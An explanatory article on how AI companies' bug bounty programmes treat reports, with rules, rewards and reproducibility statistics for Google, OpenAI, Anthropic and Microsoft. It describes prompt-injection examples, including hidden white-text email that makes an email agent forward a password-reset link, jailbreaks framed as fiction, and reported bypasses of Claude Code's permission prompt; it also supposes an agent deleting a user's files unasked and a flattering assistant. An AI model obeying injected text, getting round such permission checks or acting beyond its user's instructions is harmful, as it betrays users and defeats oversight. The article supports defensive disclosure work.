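# How AI bug bounty programmes treat design proposals and other reports that are not code fixes

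## What is a vulnerability reward programme?

A vulnerability reward programme, or bug bounty, is a standing offer by an organisation to pay outsiders who report security flaws in its products. The organisation publishes rules that set the scope, meaning the products and kinds of flaw for which it accepts reports or pays. Google has run one since November 2010. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, opened one in April 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). Microsoft and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also run programmes.

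HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* (27 July 2026 version) define a vulnerability as a software bug that would let an attacker violate "an expressed security policy", and design flaws "may qualify". People also send AI companies messages that fit this definition badly or not at all, such as complaints about what a chatbot wrote, criticisms of how a product works, and plans for making AI safer. Staff handle these messages with procedures that security teams built for software bugs.

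### Why companies buy reports

The usual argument for paying outside researchers is variety. In *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), Kara Sprague, chief executive of the bounty-hosting company HackerOne, argues that researchers bring different skills and ideas about how to attack a system. Adding more AI models does not necessarily bring the same variety, she says, since many of them were trained on similar data. Sprague sells the service, so her opinion deserves some scepticism, but her customers are spending more, with payouts to researchers up 26% year on year in the first half of 2026. She expects routine findings to earn less as automated tools pick them up. Another argument is cost, and *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) cites earlier research in which bounties often cost less than internal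 security work.

Money also affects what outsiders look for. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) studied Google's main programme before and after July 2024, when Google raised its top rewards by up to 200%. Google then received about 13 more confirmed vulnerabilities a month, a rise of roughly 37%. The evidence that the higher rewards caused this rise is inconclusive. The evidence is stronger for the increase in high-value bugs, which came from experienced researchers turning to more valuable targets and from a small number of very productive newcomers. If that is right, a company that pays nothing for some class of report should probably expect fewer good ones.

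Three other arrangements resemble a bounty. A vulnerability disclosure programme accepts reports of security flaws but promises no payment. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of 14 February 2025 promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and evaluate it promptly, and forbids reporters to demand money as a condition of disclosure. Piao and colleagues examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no established disclosure policy. A security contest has a closing date and prizes for the best entrants, whereas a bounty stays open and can reward any number of qualifying reports. A research grant pays for work before anyone knows the result, while a bounty hunter who finds nothing earns nothing.

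### The life of a report

A researcher using an AI assistant that reads and answers email might notice that changing one number in a web address displays a stranger's saved drafts.

The researcher files a report either on the company's own site, as at Google and Microsoft, or through a hosting platform. HackerOne and Bugcrowd are the two platforms that appear repeatedly in AI companies' rules. OpenAI chose Bugcrowd in 2023, and Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* runs on HackerOne. In terms updated on 20 November 2026, Microsoft asks for the product version, step-by-step instructions, a description of what an attacker could do, and a proof of concept, which is a harmless demonstration that the flaw exists and has the stated effect.

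The next step is triage, which decides whether the report is valid, how severe the flaw is and who handles it. Google's own security engineers triage around 200 reports a week, according to Google's *Frequently asked questions*. HackerOne sells triage as a paid service. According to its *How Hai Triage Works*, an AI system reviews each report, typically within 5 to 15 minutes. The system then forwards the report to human validators, queues it for a human intake analyst or, when it has enough information and confidence, closes it. HackerOne states that the system does not override analysts on validity, severity or reward, but some reports may be closed without a person reading them. Under Bugcrowd's *Assigning Submission Statuses*, a Bugcrowd security engineer confirms that a report is valid and unique before the client accepts it.

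Someone then has to reproduce the flaw. For the leaking drafts, an analyst might open two test accounts and try to read one account's drafts from the other. If the steps in the report don't work, a HackerOne analyst marks it "needs more info", and it closes automatically after 30 days in that state. The client may also repeat the test. GitLab, a software company that uses HackerOne, instructs its staff in *HackerOne Process* to "trust but verify" HackerOne's validation.

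The report then receives a severity rating. HackerOne's analysts suggest one using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard formula that gives a score from 0 to 10, and propose a payment from the client's price table. Bugcrowd has five levels, from P1 (critical) to P5 (informational). Google also assigns P-numbers, but only to order its queue. A Google report first marked P1 can earn nothing if the feature turns out to work as intended, and a P4 report can earn a substantial reward.

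A valid report then becomes a task for the product's engineers. GitLab's security staff copy it into the company's issue tracker with labels and a due date. At Google, a security engineer files a bug with the product team, and the report's status changes to "accepted". Wang and colleagues note that most reports to Google lead to no product bug, while a single report can lead to several. In the example, the product engineers add the missing ownership check. At Google, a security engineer verifies fixes like this one, and on HackerOne the original reporter may retest them.

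Programmes can pay before or after a flaw is fixed. Google's reward panel usually votes within two to three weeks of a report's acceptance, and Microsoft warns reporters that it may pay before it releases a fix. Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms* are stricter by default. The reporter qualifies only if the issue "triggers a code or configuration change", though a client's own rules can override this. Bugcrowd does not specify whether retraining a model counts as such a change.

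Publication is the last step. Under HackerOne's default setting, a resolved report becomes public within 30 days of a request if neither side objects, while a report closed any other way becomes public only if both sides agree. Bugcrowd applies nondisclosure to programmes with no stated disclosure policy, and this covers rejected submissions as well as accepted ones. Anyone who hopes to publish an idea later has reason to check the disclosure terms before submitting it through a platform.

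### How a report closes

Each organisation has its own names for the possible outcomes of a report. HackerOne also attaches points to these outcomes, which raise or lower the reporter's reputation on the platform (*Report States*).

| Outcome | HackerOne (reputation points) | Bugcrowd | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company fixed the flaw | Resolved (+7) | Resolved | Fixed |
| The report is accurate but calls for no action | Informative (0) | Informational | Won't fix |
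| The company already had the report | Duplicate (depends on how the original closed) | Duplicate | Duplicate |
| The report shows no valid flaw | Not applicable (−5) | Not applicable or not reproducible | Won't fix |
| The report is abusive, incomprehensible or an advertisement | Spam (−10) | – | – |

A report closed as "won't fix" may still be correct. Google uses the label when a product works as intended, when the impact is so small that the company accepts the risk, and when its own staff found the problem first. Bugcrowd once used it for submissions that were technically true but irrelevant in context, already mitigated or an accepted risk, and later replaced it with the more neutral "informational". HackerOne's "informative" often marks an accepted risk or a report outside the scope. Its "not applicable" label is harsher, and means that the report contains no valid reproducible issue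 and that the reporter has not demonstrated any security implications.

Bugcrowd's P5 rating also leads to the informational status. It covers accepted business risks and findings that affect neither the company nor its users, and it carries no reward. Under Bugcrowd's *Opt-In Program*, a client must ask if it wants specified P5 findings to enter its workflow for accepted submissions. A correct but minor observation can therefore stop at Bugcrowd without anyone at the AI company assessing it. As of July 2024, OpenAI's rules offered neither money nor points for P5 findings.

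### First reporters and the company's discretion

Normally, only the first person to report a flaw gets paid. Google's February 2025 rules described this as "First in, best dressed". At Microsoft, a later reporter who supplies new information may receive the difference in value. Microsoft's guidelines are less clear about flaws that its own staff already know about. The eligibility criteria exclude them, but under the accompanying FAQ, the first outside reporter can still qualify if Microsoft has not released a fix.

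The rule rewards speed, and it depends on someone who can tell whether two reports describe the same flaw. HackerOne lets a company close reports as duplicates when one repair resolves them all. That works well for a missing ownership check but is harder to apply to a language model, where hundreds of differently worded prompts may exploit one weakness or several. *AI Bug Bounty*, HackerOne's guide for companies, recommends a fixed payment per severity level for AI safety issues because many methods can trigger the same issue.

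Even the first person to report a real flaw has no firm right to payment. Google described its programme in February 2025 as "experimental and discretionary", and Microsoft reserves "sole discretion" over which submissions qualify. A reporter who disagrees with Microsoft can request one re-review within 30 days, after which the decision is final. Published reward tables are therefore only a guide, and reporters have little recourse if a company pays less.

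### Safe harbour

Probing another organisation's computers can break anti-hacking laws even when the researcher means to help. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith. HackerOne counts testing as good faith if its sole purpose is to find or correct a flaw, the researcher takes care to avoid harm, and the results are used mainly to make systems safer, which rules out extortion.

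HackerOne (2026) announced a separate safe harbour for AI research on 20 January. A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* waives the terms of service that would prevent such research, promises not to take legal action against researchers for bypassing technical protections, and agrees to make it known that a researcher acted in good faith if somebody else sues. The protection extends to tests for an "unintended outcome", so it can cover work on model behaviour that exposes no conventional vulnerability.

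The promise binds only the company that makes it, which matters when researchers test AI systems that visit other firms' websites. Microsoft warns that third parties may still take legal action. Companies differ over who judges whether a researcher acted in good faith. HackerOne advises them not to decide alone, but Anthropic, in its policy of February 2025, and Microsoft, in its terms of November 2026, reserve the decision for themselves. Researchers in the United States have some further reassurance because the Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would stop seeking charges over good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law, as CyberScoop reported.

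A programme can offer safe harbour, or legal protection for researchers, without paying for their reports. In July 2024 OpenAI extended safe harbour to research on its models' behaviour but refused to pay for that research, with narrow exceptions.

### Attacks on AI systems

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. For example, a user might present a request for weapon instructions as a scene in a novel. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on many forbidden questions.

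Prompt injection exploits a different weakness: a language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and can fail to distinguish them. In a direct injection, the attacker types instructions into the system, such as a command for a shop's chatbot to ignore its owner's rules and reveal them. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the system will read later, such as a web page or an email, and the system then acts against its user.

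Indirect injection does most damage to AI agents, which are systems in which a language model uses tools, such as a browser or an email account, to carry out a task over several steps. OpenAI (2026) describes the danger as attacker text that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it take a harmful action or leak the victim's sensitive information. As in an ordinary break-in, the victim never agreed to this, whereas a person who jailbreaks a chatbot gets what they asked for. Companies' rules reflect this difference. Piao and colleagues found prompt injection in scope in 71% of cases and jailbreaking in 27%.

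### Four kinds of submission

The draft leak in the imaginary email assistant is a code bug. The developers meant the server to check who owned each draft but left the check out. An analyst can reproduce the leak, and an engineer can fix it with a small change.

Now suppose the same assistant can send mail without asking its user. A researcher emails a test account a message containing instructions in white text on a white background, and the assistant forwards the account's latest password-reset link. The code works as written, but the weakness is in how the product is meant to work, so this is a design flaw with a demonstrated attack. Google's rules of February 2025 covered flaws in a product's design as well as in its code, if they seriously exposed users' data or let someone tamper with it. Google also uses the term "abuse risk" for a working product feature that can cause harm when someone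 uses it in an unexpected way.

A design proposal suggests a change to the product without demonstrating an attack. For example, a customer might suggest that the assistant ask for confirmation before emailing a new address. That change would have stopped the theft of the reset link, but the customer has given the analyst nothing to reproduce. Security engineers call such a change hardening, meaning that it makes future attacks more difficult without closing a specific known flaw.

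A strategy submission is a plan or argument about how a company should train, deploy or govern its AI, again with no demonstrated attack. One example is a twenty-page paper urging the assistant's developer to keep all its agents away from email until outside auditors have tested them. Neither HackerOne nor Bugcrowd lists a status for such ideas. An analyst who applied HackerOne's definitions literally would probably close the paper as "not applicable", which would deduct five points from the submitter's reputation. A more lenient analyst might choose "informative". Both outcomes are inferences, because HackerOne's definitions are general and do not mention strategy submissions.

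## What do AI companies pay for?

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft pay different amounts and use different terms, but they pay for similar kinds of reports. The researcher has to show that an attacker can harm someone else or take something that belongs to the company, and staff have to be able to repeat the attack. Someone who gets a chatbot to swear at them usually earns nothing, because this harms nobody else.

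Bounty rules change often. Microsoft has revised its rules for the Copilot assistant 16 times since October 2023, so a reward quoted without a date isn't much use.

### Google

Google began paying for reports of flaws in its generative AI products in October 2023, when it extended its programme for abuse risks. Under the original rules, which were fairly loose, Google (2023) accepted any behaviour that "clearly meets our qualifications for a valid security or abuse issue". It excluded harm people could already do with other tools, such as using a chatbot to find a flaw that a public code scanner would also find.

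On 6 October 2025 Google moved AI flaws into a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program. In *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, Google vice-presidents Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) presented this as a way to clarify which abuse issues qualify. Each of the programme's eight categories describes something an attacker achieves. The descriptions here follow SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

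| Category | What the attacker achieves |
|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Changes a victim's account or data, with a clear security impact |
| Sensitive data exfiltration | Leaks a victim's sensitive information without the victim's approval |
| Phishing enablement | Plants lasting web code on a Google-branded page, where other users see it without a "user-generated content" warning and could plausibly fall for it |
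| Model theft | Copies a model's parameters, the numbers that hold what it learned in training |
| Context manipulation | Persistently tampers with a victim's AI environment |
| Access control bypass | Extracts other data that should be out of reach |
| Unauthorised product use | Switches on server-side features without authorisation |
| Cross-user denial of service | Persistently stops an AI product from working for someone else |

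The reward also depends on the product, which Google places in one of three tiers. The flagship tier contains the AI features of Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications. The standard tier contains AI Studio, the coding agent Jules and the non-core Workspace applications. Most other AI features are in the "other" tier. Google pays up to $20,000 for a rogue action in a flagship product, $15,000 in a standard one and $10,000 in the "other" tier. For sensitive data exfiltration, it pays up to $15,000 in the flagship and standard tiers and $10,000 in the "other" tier. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* lists rewards of up to $5,000 for phishing enablement and model theft. The lowest reward is $100, for cross-user denial of service in a standard product, according to VPNHub's *Google launches AI vulnerability reward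 program*.

Google applies the same multipliers for report quality and novelty to these base rewards as in its main programme. They can raise a single reward to $30,000, which is one and a half times the highest base reward. One panel reviews every report and pays the highest amount available across the abuse and security tables.

Press accounts disagree about whether Google pays for reports of prompt injection. SecurityWeek lists it among the exclusions, alongside jailbreaks, while TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists it among the vulnerabilities that Google rewards. The accounts probably differ because Google bases rewards on an attack's effect rather than its technique. Hidden text that makes Gemini delete a victim's files would be a rogue action, but if it only makes Gemini write something odd, that would be a content issue, which Google wants users to report through the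 product's feedback button.

It is a little surprising that a researcher can earn four times as much for changing one user's data as for stealing a whole model, which may have cost far more to build than any single account is worth. Google may expect serious model theft to come through its servers, where other reward tables apply, or the programme may give priority to users.

### OpenAI's two programmes

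OpenAI divides its public rewards between a Security Bug Bounty and a Safety Bug Bounty. The security programme covers conventional flaws in products such as ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the API Platform, which developers use to connect their own software to OpenAI's models. In July 2024 it paid $200 to $6,500 for most flaws, with a maximum of $20,000. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that a critical flaw in a core product can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000.

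The bonuses account for the remaining $72,000. OpenAI multiplies the base reward for a high-quality report and adds a loyalty bonus that grows over five tiers. It also plans short campaigns with separate bonus pools for newly launched features. The new rates apply to reports still awaiting a decision, and anyone OpenAI paid in the 30 days before the announcement receives the difference.

Some model behaviour looks like a security flaw but earns no bounty. ChatGPT can run Python code in a sandbox, an environment isolated from OpenAI's other systems. Researchers who got it to run a command sometimes believed they had broken into a server. In its July 2024 rules, OpenAI described running code in the sandbox as an intended feature and told reporters to include technical details of the machine, so that staff could check whether the code had escaped. OpenAI also excluded the content of prompts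 and responses unless it had a directly verifiable security impact on a product in scope.

The Safety Bug Bounty, which OpenAI opened on 25 March 2026, accepts some issues that don't meet the definition of a security vulnerability. It has three areas:

- **Agentic risks.** This area covers attacks in which a third party's text hijacks a victim's agent, agents that perform forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale, and other harmful agent behaviour if the harm is plausible and material. It includes attacks through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools and data.
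- **Proprietary information.** A researcher can report model output that reveals proprietary information related to reasoning, or a flaw that exposes other company secrets.
- **Account and platform integrity.** Examples include getting past controls against automated use, manipulating the signals by which OpenAI decides whether to trust an account, and evading a ban.

OpenAI pays the programme's maximum reward of $7,500 only for a report that describes a severe, consistently reproducible issue and includes clear recommended steps or mitigations, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI therefore wants ideas for improving its products, at least when they come with a demonstrated attack. It may also reward flaws outside the programme's three areas, case by case, if they create a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete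 remediation steps".

The safety and security teams triage these reports together and can move them between programmes, which may greatly change the reward. A missing ownership check that exposes a user's emails belongs in the security programme, because it gives someone access to data beyond their permissions. A critical flaw in that programme can earn $30,000. If an attacker gets the same emails by hijacking the user's agent with hidden text, the attack fits the safety programme, which has a much lower maximum reward. The user loses the same emails either way, so the harm makes it hard to justify a higher reward for reporting the missing check, although that flaw is probably easier to confirm and repair.

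### Anthropic

Anthropic's public programme on HackerOne covers its infrastructure and code. In its policy of 7 May 2026, Anthropic gives a separate email address for jailbreaks and other problems with what its models write. Reporters must supply a working proof of concept, and Anthropic pays nothing for a report with too little detail for staff to reproduce the flaw. It pays one reward for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause.

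Anthropic's programme distinguishes core from non-core products. The policy doesn't list the core ones, but it covers some borderline cases. A product released as a beta or research preview counts as non-core for its first month. A flaw in a GitHub Action, an automated task attached to a code repository, also counts as non-core unless the reporter shows that it affects a core asset. If non-core flaws earn less, as the distinction suggests, a researcher who finds a flaw in a beta or research preview during launch week has some reason to delay reporting it until the month is over, but somebody else might report it first and take the whole reward.

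The policy itself names only one sum, $100, which Anthropic can choose to pay for two kinds of report: those that lead the company to update its documentation to describe a security risk, and those about a flaw that a third party fixes with Anthropic coordinating. The documentation award is unusual because it rewards a report that changes no code. A researcher who shows that users misunderstand a dangerous setting could earn it even if Anthropic leaves the setting unchanged.

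Anthropic also warns that some valid reports may earn nothing for now. Its coding agent, Claude Code, asks for permission before it runs commands, and researchers have found ways to bypass that request. Anthropic is working on a broader fix and expects to close many further reports as duplicates if the fix would cover them. Microsoft has a similar exclusion for types of flaw for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations".

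### Microsoft

Microsoft pays $100 to $30,000 for flaws in the consumer version of Copilot. The products in scope include the website, the mobile apps, the Edge browser and the versions on WhatsApp and Telegram. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised on 20 October 2026, lists 14 types of flaw. Twelve are familiar from ordinary web security, and the other two, which are specific to AI, earn at most $8,000. The top reward goes to attacks that inject code or exploit unsafe handling of incoming data.

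Microsoft uses the term "inference manipulation" for interfering with a model's response without changing the model. This includes prompt injection and small alterations to an input, such as an image, that cause a wrong answer. It uses "inferential information disclosure" for attacks that use a model's answers to work out something confidential about its training data, its internal structure or another user's input.

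The amount depends on severity, which Microsoft rates using a classification for AI systems that it introduced in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023). Microsoft currently rates a prompt injection as critical if it steals another user's data, or performs privileged actions for that user, without the victim doing anything. If the victim has to click something, the rating falls to important. An injection that affects only the attacker typically earns nothing.

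Microsoft rates inferential disclosure mostly by how confidential the information is. It rates building a working copy of a confidential model from its answers as critical, reconstructing a confidential training record as important, and finding out whether a particular record was in the training data as moderate. The attacker must also reach a sufficient level of confidence or accuracy. Microsoft doesn't regard extracting a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot, as a vulnerability.

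Until October 2026, Microsoft also based the reward on three levels of report quality. It now divides reports into "complete" and "not complete", and pays a tenth as much for an incomplete one. The amounts for inference manipulation changed as follows:

| Severity | Before 20 October 2026 (high, medium, low quality) | Since then (complete, not complete) |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | $8,000, $5,000, $2,000 | $8,000, $800 |
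| Important | $4,000, $2,500, $1,250 | $4,000, $400 |
| Moderate | $1,000, $500, $250 | $1,000, $100 |
| Low | $0 | $0 |

Under Microsoft's old system, described in its *Example Report Submissions to the MSRC*, a low-quality report contained enough information to reproduce the flaw but no reliable proof of concept. A medium-quality report included a reliable proof of concept, and a high-quality report also explained the cause correctly. Microsoft's bounty for the .NET software platform already used the new labels, and SecurityWeek reported that a complete report there includes a fully functional exploit. If Microsoft applies the same standard to Copilot, a researcher who describes a critical injection accurately but can't make it work reliably would now receive $800 instead of $2,000.

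The examples page also reproduces a model report about a flaw in Windows, in which the author suggests how Microsoft might fix it. None of the three quality levels required such a suggestion.

Microsoft runs a separate bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version built into its office software. In May 2026 it offered the same amounts there for critical and important cases of inference manipulation, but nothing for moderate ones.

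### The same attack under different rules

| Programme | Date of rules | Main subject | Rewards named in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | October 2025 | Eight kinds of harm through AI products | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers |
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | November 2026 | Conventional security flaws | Up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products, $100,000 for exceptional ones and $172,000 with bonuses |
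| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | March 2026 | Agents, proprietary information, account and platform integrity | Up to $7,500 |
| Anthropic on HackerOne | May 2026 | Infrastructure and code | $100 for a documentation change or a third party's fix |
| Microsoft Copilot | October 2026 | Conventional flaws and two AI-specific types | $100 to $30,000, with at most $8,000 for the AI-specific types |

The imaginary email assistant shows more clearly how much the rules differ. A message with hidden white text made it forward a password-reset link to an attacker. If the assistant were a Gmail feature, Google would probably class the attack as sensitive data exfiltration in a flagship product, with a base reward of up to $15,000. OpenAI would pay up to $7,500 under its safety programme. Microsoft would pay $8,000 for a complete report if the theft needed no action from the victim and $4,000 if it needed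 a click. It could pay more if staff also accepted the theft as ordinary information disclosure, because Microsoft gives each report the highest award it qualifies for.

Anthropic's decision is harder to predict because its policy excludes issues "related to model content and responses" but doesn't mention prompt injection. An analyst could treat the forwarded link as a bad response by the model, or as a failure of the software that let the model send it. All of these outcomes are inferences from general rules.

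There are smaller disagreements too. Google pays for some denial-of-service attacks, which Anthropic and Microsoft exclude.

### Why AI flaws are hard to reproduce

A missing ownership check leaks a stranger's drafts every time, but an attack on a language model may work only some of the time. The model produces text piece by piece, assigning a probability to each possible next piece, and the software around it usually chooses among them partly at random. The same malicious email can therefore succeed once and fail five minutes later.

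Google's staff ran into this problem early. Brown and Jaycox (2024) wrote in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that even a well-written report with a clear video was sometimes not enough. Closely related models can react differently to the same request, and further training can make a flaw disappear and later return. Even an unchanged model may respond differently to the same input. An analyst who can't reproduce a flaw therefore can't tell whether the report is wrong, the test is wrong, or the flaw rarely appears.

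Ruling out the last possibility takes many attempts. If a flaw appears once in a hundred attempts, an analyst who tries ten times has a 90% chance of missing it, and would need 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The problem is worse with agents, because an attack on an agent often needs several steps to succeed. The email assistant has to read the hidden text, follow it, find the reset link and send it to the attacker. If each step works 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole attack works only 41% of the time.

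Companies have tried to narrow down the possible causes. Microsoft asks Copilot researchers to type a command that displays the conversation's ID and to include it in their report, presumably so that staff can look up the exchange. In December 2024 Google was exploring ways to collect similar information without invading users' privacy. Anthropic leaves this work to the reporter.

Randomness also makes it harder to confirm that a repair worked. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes this difficulty, along with the problems of classifying and reporting AI flaws. Suppose that retraining cuts an attack's success rate from 50% to 5%. An engineer who then tries the attack ten times has about a 60% chance of seeing it fail every time, and may wrongly conclude that it no longer works.

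### OpenAI's 50% threshold

Under OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, an attack in which a third party's text hijacks an agent must be "reproducible at least 50% of the time". The announcement doesn't specify the number of trials or whether OpenAI relies on the reporter's count or its own.

The strength of the evidence depends on the number of trials. Suppose a researcher runs the white-text attack ten times and it works seven times. The observed rate is 70%, so the attack passes. But an attack with a true success rate of exactly 50% has about a 17% chance of succeeding at least seven times in ten trials, because 176 of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of successes and failures contain seven or more successes. Seven successes in ten trials are therefore only weak evidence that an attack works more than half the time.

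Selective reporting weakens the evidence further. If an attack works half the time, a researcher who runs three batches of ten trials and submits only the best has a 43% chance of reporting at least seven successes. Seventy successes in 100 trials would be far more convincing, since the same attack would do that well in only about one in 25,000 such runs.

The next table gives the chance that an attack appears to meet the threshold, depending on how often it really works.

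| True success rate | At least 5 successes in 10 | At least 50 successes in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | Under 0.1% |
| 40% | 37% | 3% |
| 50% | 62% | 54% |
| 60% | 83% | 98% |
| 70% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

With ten trials, more than a third of attacks that work 40% of the time would pass a 50% threshold, and about a sixth of those that work 60% of the time would fail it. Running a hundred trials nearly eliminates both errors. An attack that works exactly 50% of the time has about an even chance of passing, regardless of the number of trials.

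The threshold saves staff time. An analyst who tries an attack five times has a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once if its success rate is 50%, compared with 23% if its success rate is 5%. A numerical threshold is also clearer than Microsoft's old requirement that a proof of concept work "reliably within a reasonable period of time".

But reliability is a poor measure of danger. If the white-text email works 5% of the time, an attacker who sends it to 1,000 users of the assistant can expect to steal about 50 reset links. Sending more emails costs almost nothing, and the 950 failures don't help the victims. It would probably make more sense to lower the required success rate for severe harms and ask the reporter for a log of many trials. OpenAI's case-by-case clause allows exceptions, although SecurityWeek's account of the $7,500 maximum also mentions consistent reproducibility.

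### Reports and payments so far

Google has published the most about its results. In the first year after it opened its programme to generative AI, it received over 140 reports and paid out more than $50,000, according to Brown and Jaycox. About one report in six, or roughly 23, led a product team to make a change. That rate was similar to the one across Google's other programmes, so AI reports were apparently about as likely to be useful as ordinary ones, despite being difficult to reproduce.

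Google paid much larger sums at an invitation-only AI hacking event in Tokyo in April 2025. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* lists more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards from the event. That is about $5,700 per report filed, compared with about $360 in the first year. The invited researchers were presumably more experienced, and Wang and colleagues found evidence that experienced researchers find more valuable bugs, but Google may also have paid higher rates at the event.

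Kotsovinos and Flynn put Google's total payments for AI-related issues by October 2025 at over $430,000. The figures don't quite add up, since payments from the first year and the Tokyo event alone come to more than $450,000. Google may have counted some of the Tokyo rewards under another heading. It still seems to have paid most of its two-year total for AI flaws during the few days in Tokyo, and rather little through its ordinary public channel.

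AI was also a small part of Google's spending on outside researchers. The company paid over $17 million across all its programmes in 2025. At a cloud computing event that June, it paid $1.6 million for 130 reports. At another event, in Mexico City, it paid $566,000 for 107 reports on AI, Android and cloud products, but it doesn't say how much of that was for AI. Its Chrome programme has also started to reward reports of flaws in the browser's AI features, so the AI programme's total won't include everything Google pays for AI reports.

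The figures for 2026 are less specific. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026) reported that Microsoft paid over $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports between July 2025 and June 2026. The number of researchers it paid rose from 344 to 562 in a year. These figures cover the whole company, and part of the increase came from Microsoft's decision to accept flaws in open-source and third-party code. The news aggregator Particle News, in *OpenAI launches safety bug bounty to catch AI abuse*, reported that OpenAI had rewarded 409 issues between April 2023 and the launch of its safety programme in March 2026. Those rewards came from the security programme, which excluded most complaints about model behaviour.

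## Why are most jailbreaks excluded?

OpenAI has refused to pay for jailbreaks since it opened its first bounty in April 2023, as The Verge Today's *Openai bug bounty chatgpt no jailbreak* noted. OpenAI explained in its rules that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and that addressing them often takes substantial research. It still used this wording in July 2024 and listed examples of work it would not pay for, such as getting a model to say bad things, explain how to do bad things or write malicious code.

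OpenAI asked people to send such reports through a separate form so that its researchers could use them to improve the model. It allowed rewards for academic research on model safety "in some very limited cases", so a careful study had a slightly better chance of payment than a jailbreak transcript. Researchers applied by emailing a paper.

In October 2023, Google similarly excluded reports of harm that people could already do with other tools, and of "violative, misleading, or factually incorrect content in your own session". Suppose a user persuades the imaginary email assistant to write a convincing scam message, then reports it. Google could have rejected the report on either ground, since the user could have written the message without the assistant and produced it in their own session.

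Anthropic's bounty policy of May 2026 excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). The policy gives a separate email address for reporting these problems but mentions no payment for such reports. In February 2025, Anthropic directed jailbreak reports to its user safety address instead.

### Google's reasons

In Google's fullest explanation, from December 2024, Brown and Jaycox argued that a jailbreak typically affects only the session of the user who performs it, which makes its impact hard to assess.

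They also worried about duplicates, because Google pays only the first person to report a flaw, and two jailbreaks that look different may exploit the same weakness.

They also argued that any model may have infinitely many possible jailbreaks, and that fully mitigating them may be infeasible. If so, a company that paid a fixed price for each jailbreak could keep paying forever without making its model safe.

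Brown and Jaycox accepted that jailbreaks have real negative effects, and reported that researchers kept asking Google to include them. Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to classify their impact and recognise duplicates.

Google kept the exclusion when it opened its separate AI programme in October 2025, and added a reason for it. SecurityWeek quoted Google as saying that a reward programme is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues", because its purpose is to attract security and abuse reports with timely rewards. Google argues that content problems need long-term work on trends across many reports. According to Kotsovinos and Flynn, the feedback function in each product captures technical details that help with safety training across a whole model.

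The argument about time is not very convincing by itself, because some programmes already pay before a fix is ready. A company could reward a good jailbreak report promptly and then spend a year on the repair.

The argument about trends is better, especially for alignment issues, which Google also excludes. The term loosely covers model behaviour that developers or users don't want, often with no attacker involved. For example, the email assistant might praise every draft, however bad. One transcript can't show whether it flatters people generally or did so once, but thousands of feedback reports might. However, the feedback button doesn't suit a researcher who has spent a month measuring the tendency and has a dataset to hand over.

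### What OpenAI changed in 2026

OpenAI relaxed its original rule in the Safety Bug Bounty of March 2026. The programme's clause on other harmful behaviour by agents doesn't require an attacker, so OpenAI might pay for a complaint about alignment. For example, a report that an agent deleted its user's files without being told to might qualify, although OpenAI doesn't give this example.

Jailbreaks stayed out of scope. OpenAI mentions those that produce rude language or information that anyone can easily find with a search engine. It is less clear whether serious jailbreaks are also excluded. One sentence excludes all jailbreaks, but another excludes general content-policy bypasses "without demonstrable safety or abuse impact", which suggests that a bypass with such an impact might qualify. A researcher who relied on the case-by-case clause would still need to identify "discrete remediation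 steps", so part of the 2023 rule about discrete bugs remains.

OpenAI does pay for some jailbreaks through private campaigns, each covering a particular type of harm. Anthropic started paying for jailbreaks earlier.

### Anthropic's bounty for universal jailbreaks

By August 2024, Anthropic was already rewarding invited researchers for finding safety issues in its public models. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) therefore went a little too far in reporting that month that no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs. Anthropic now offered the invited researchers up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak against safeguards it hadn't yet released, provided the jailbreak exposed a weakness in a high-risk area, such as chemical or biological weapons.

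According to HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, a jailbreak counted as universal if it got answers to a defined number of specific harmful questions, which made "universal" testable. The safeguards became known as Constitutional Classifiers, filters that follow a written list of principles about what content to allow. MSPoweruser's *You won't easily jailbreak Anthropic's Claude AI models anymore* reports that 183 people spent over 3,000 hours in two months trying to get past them.

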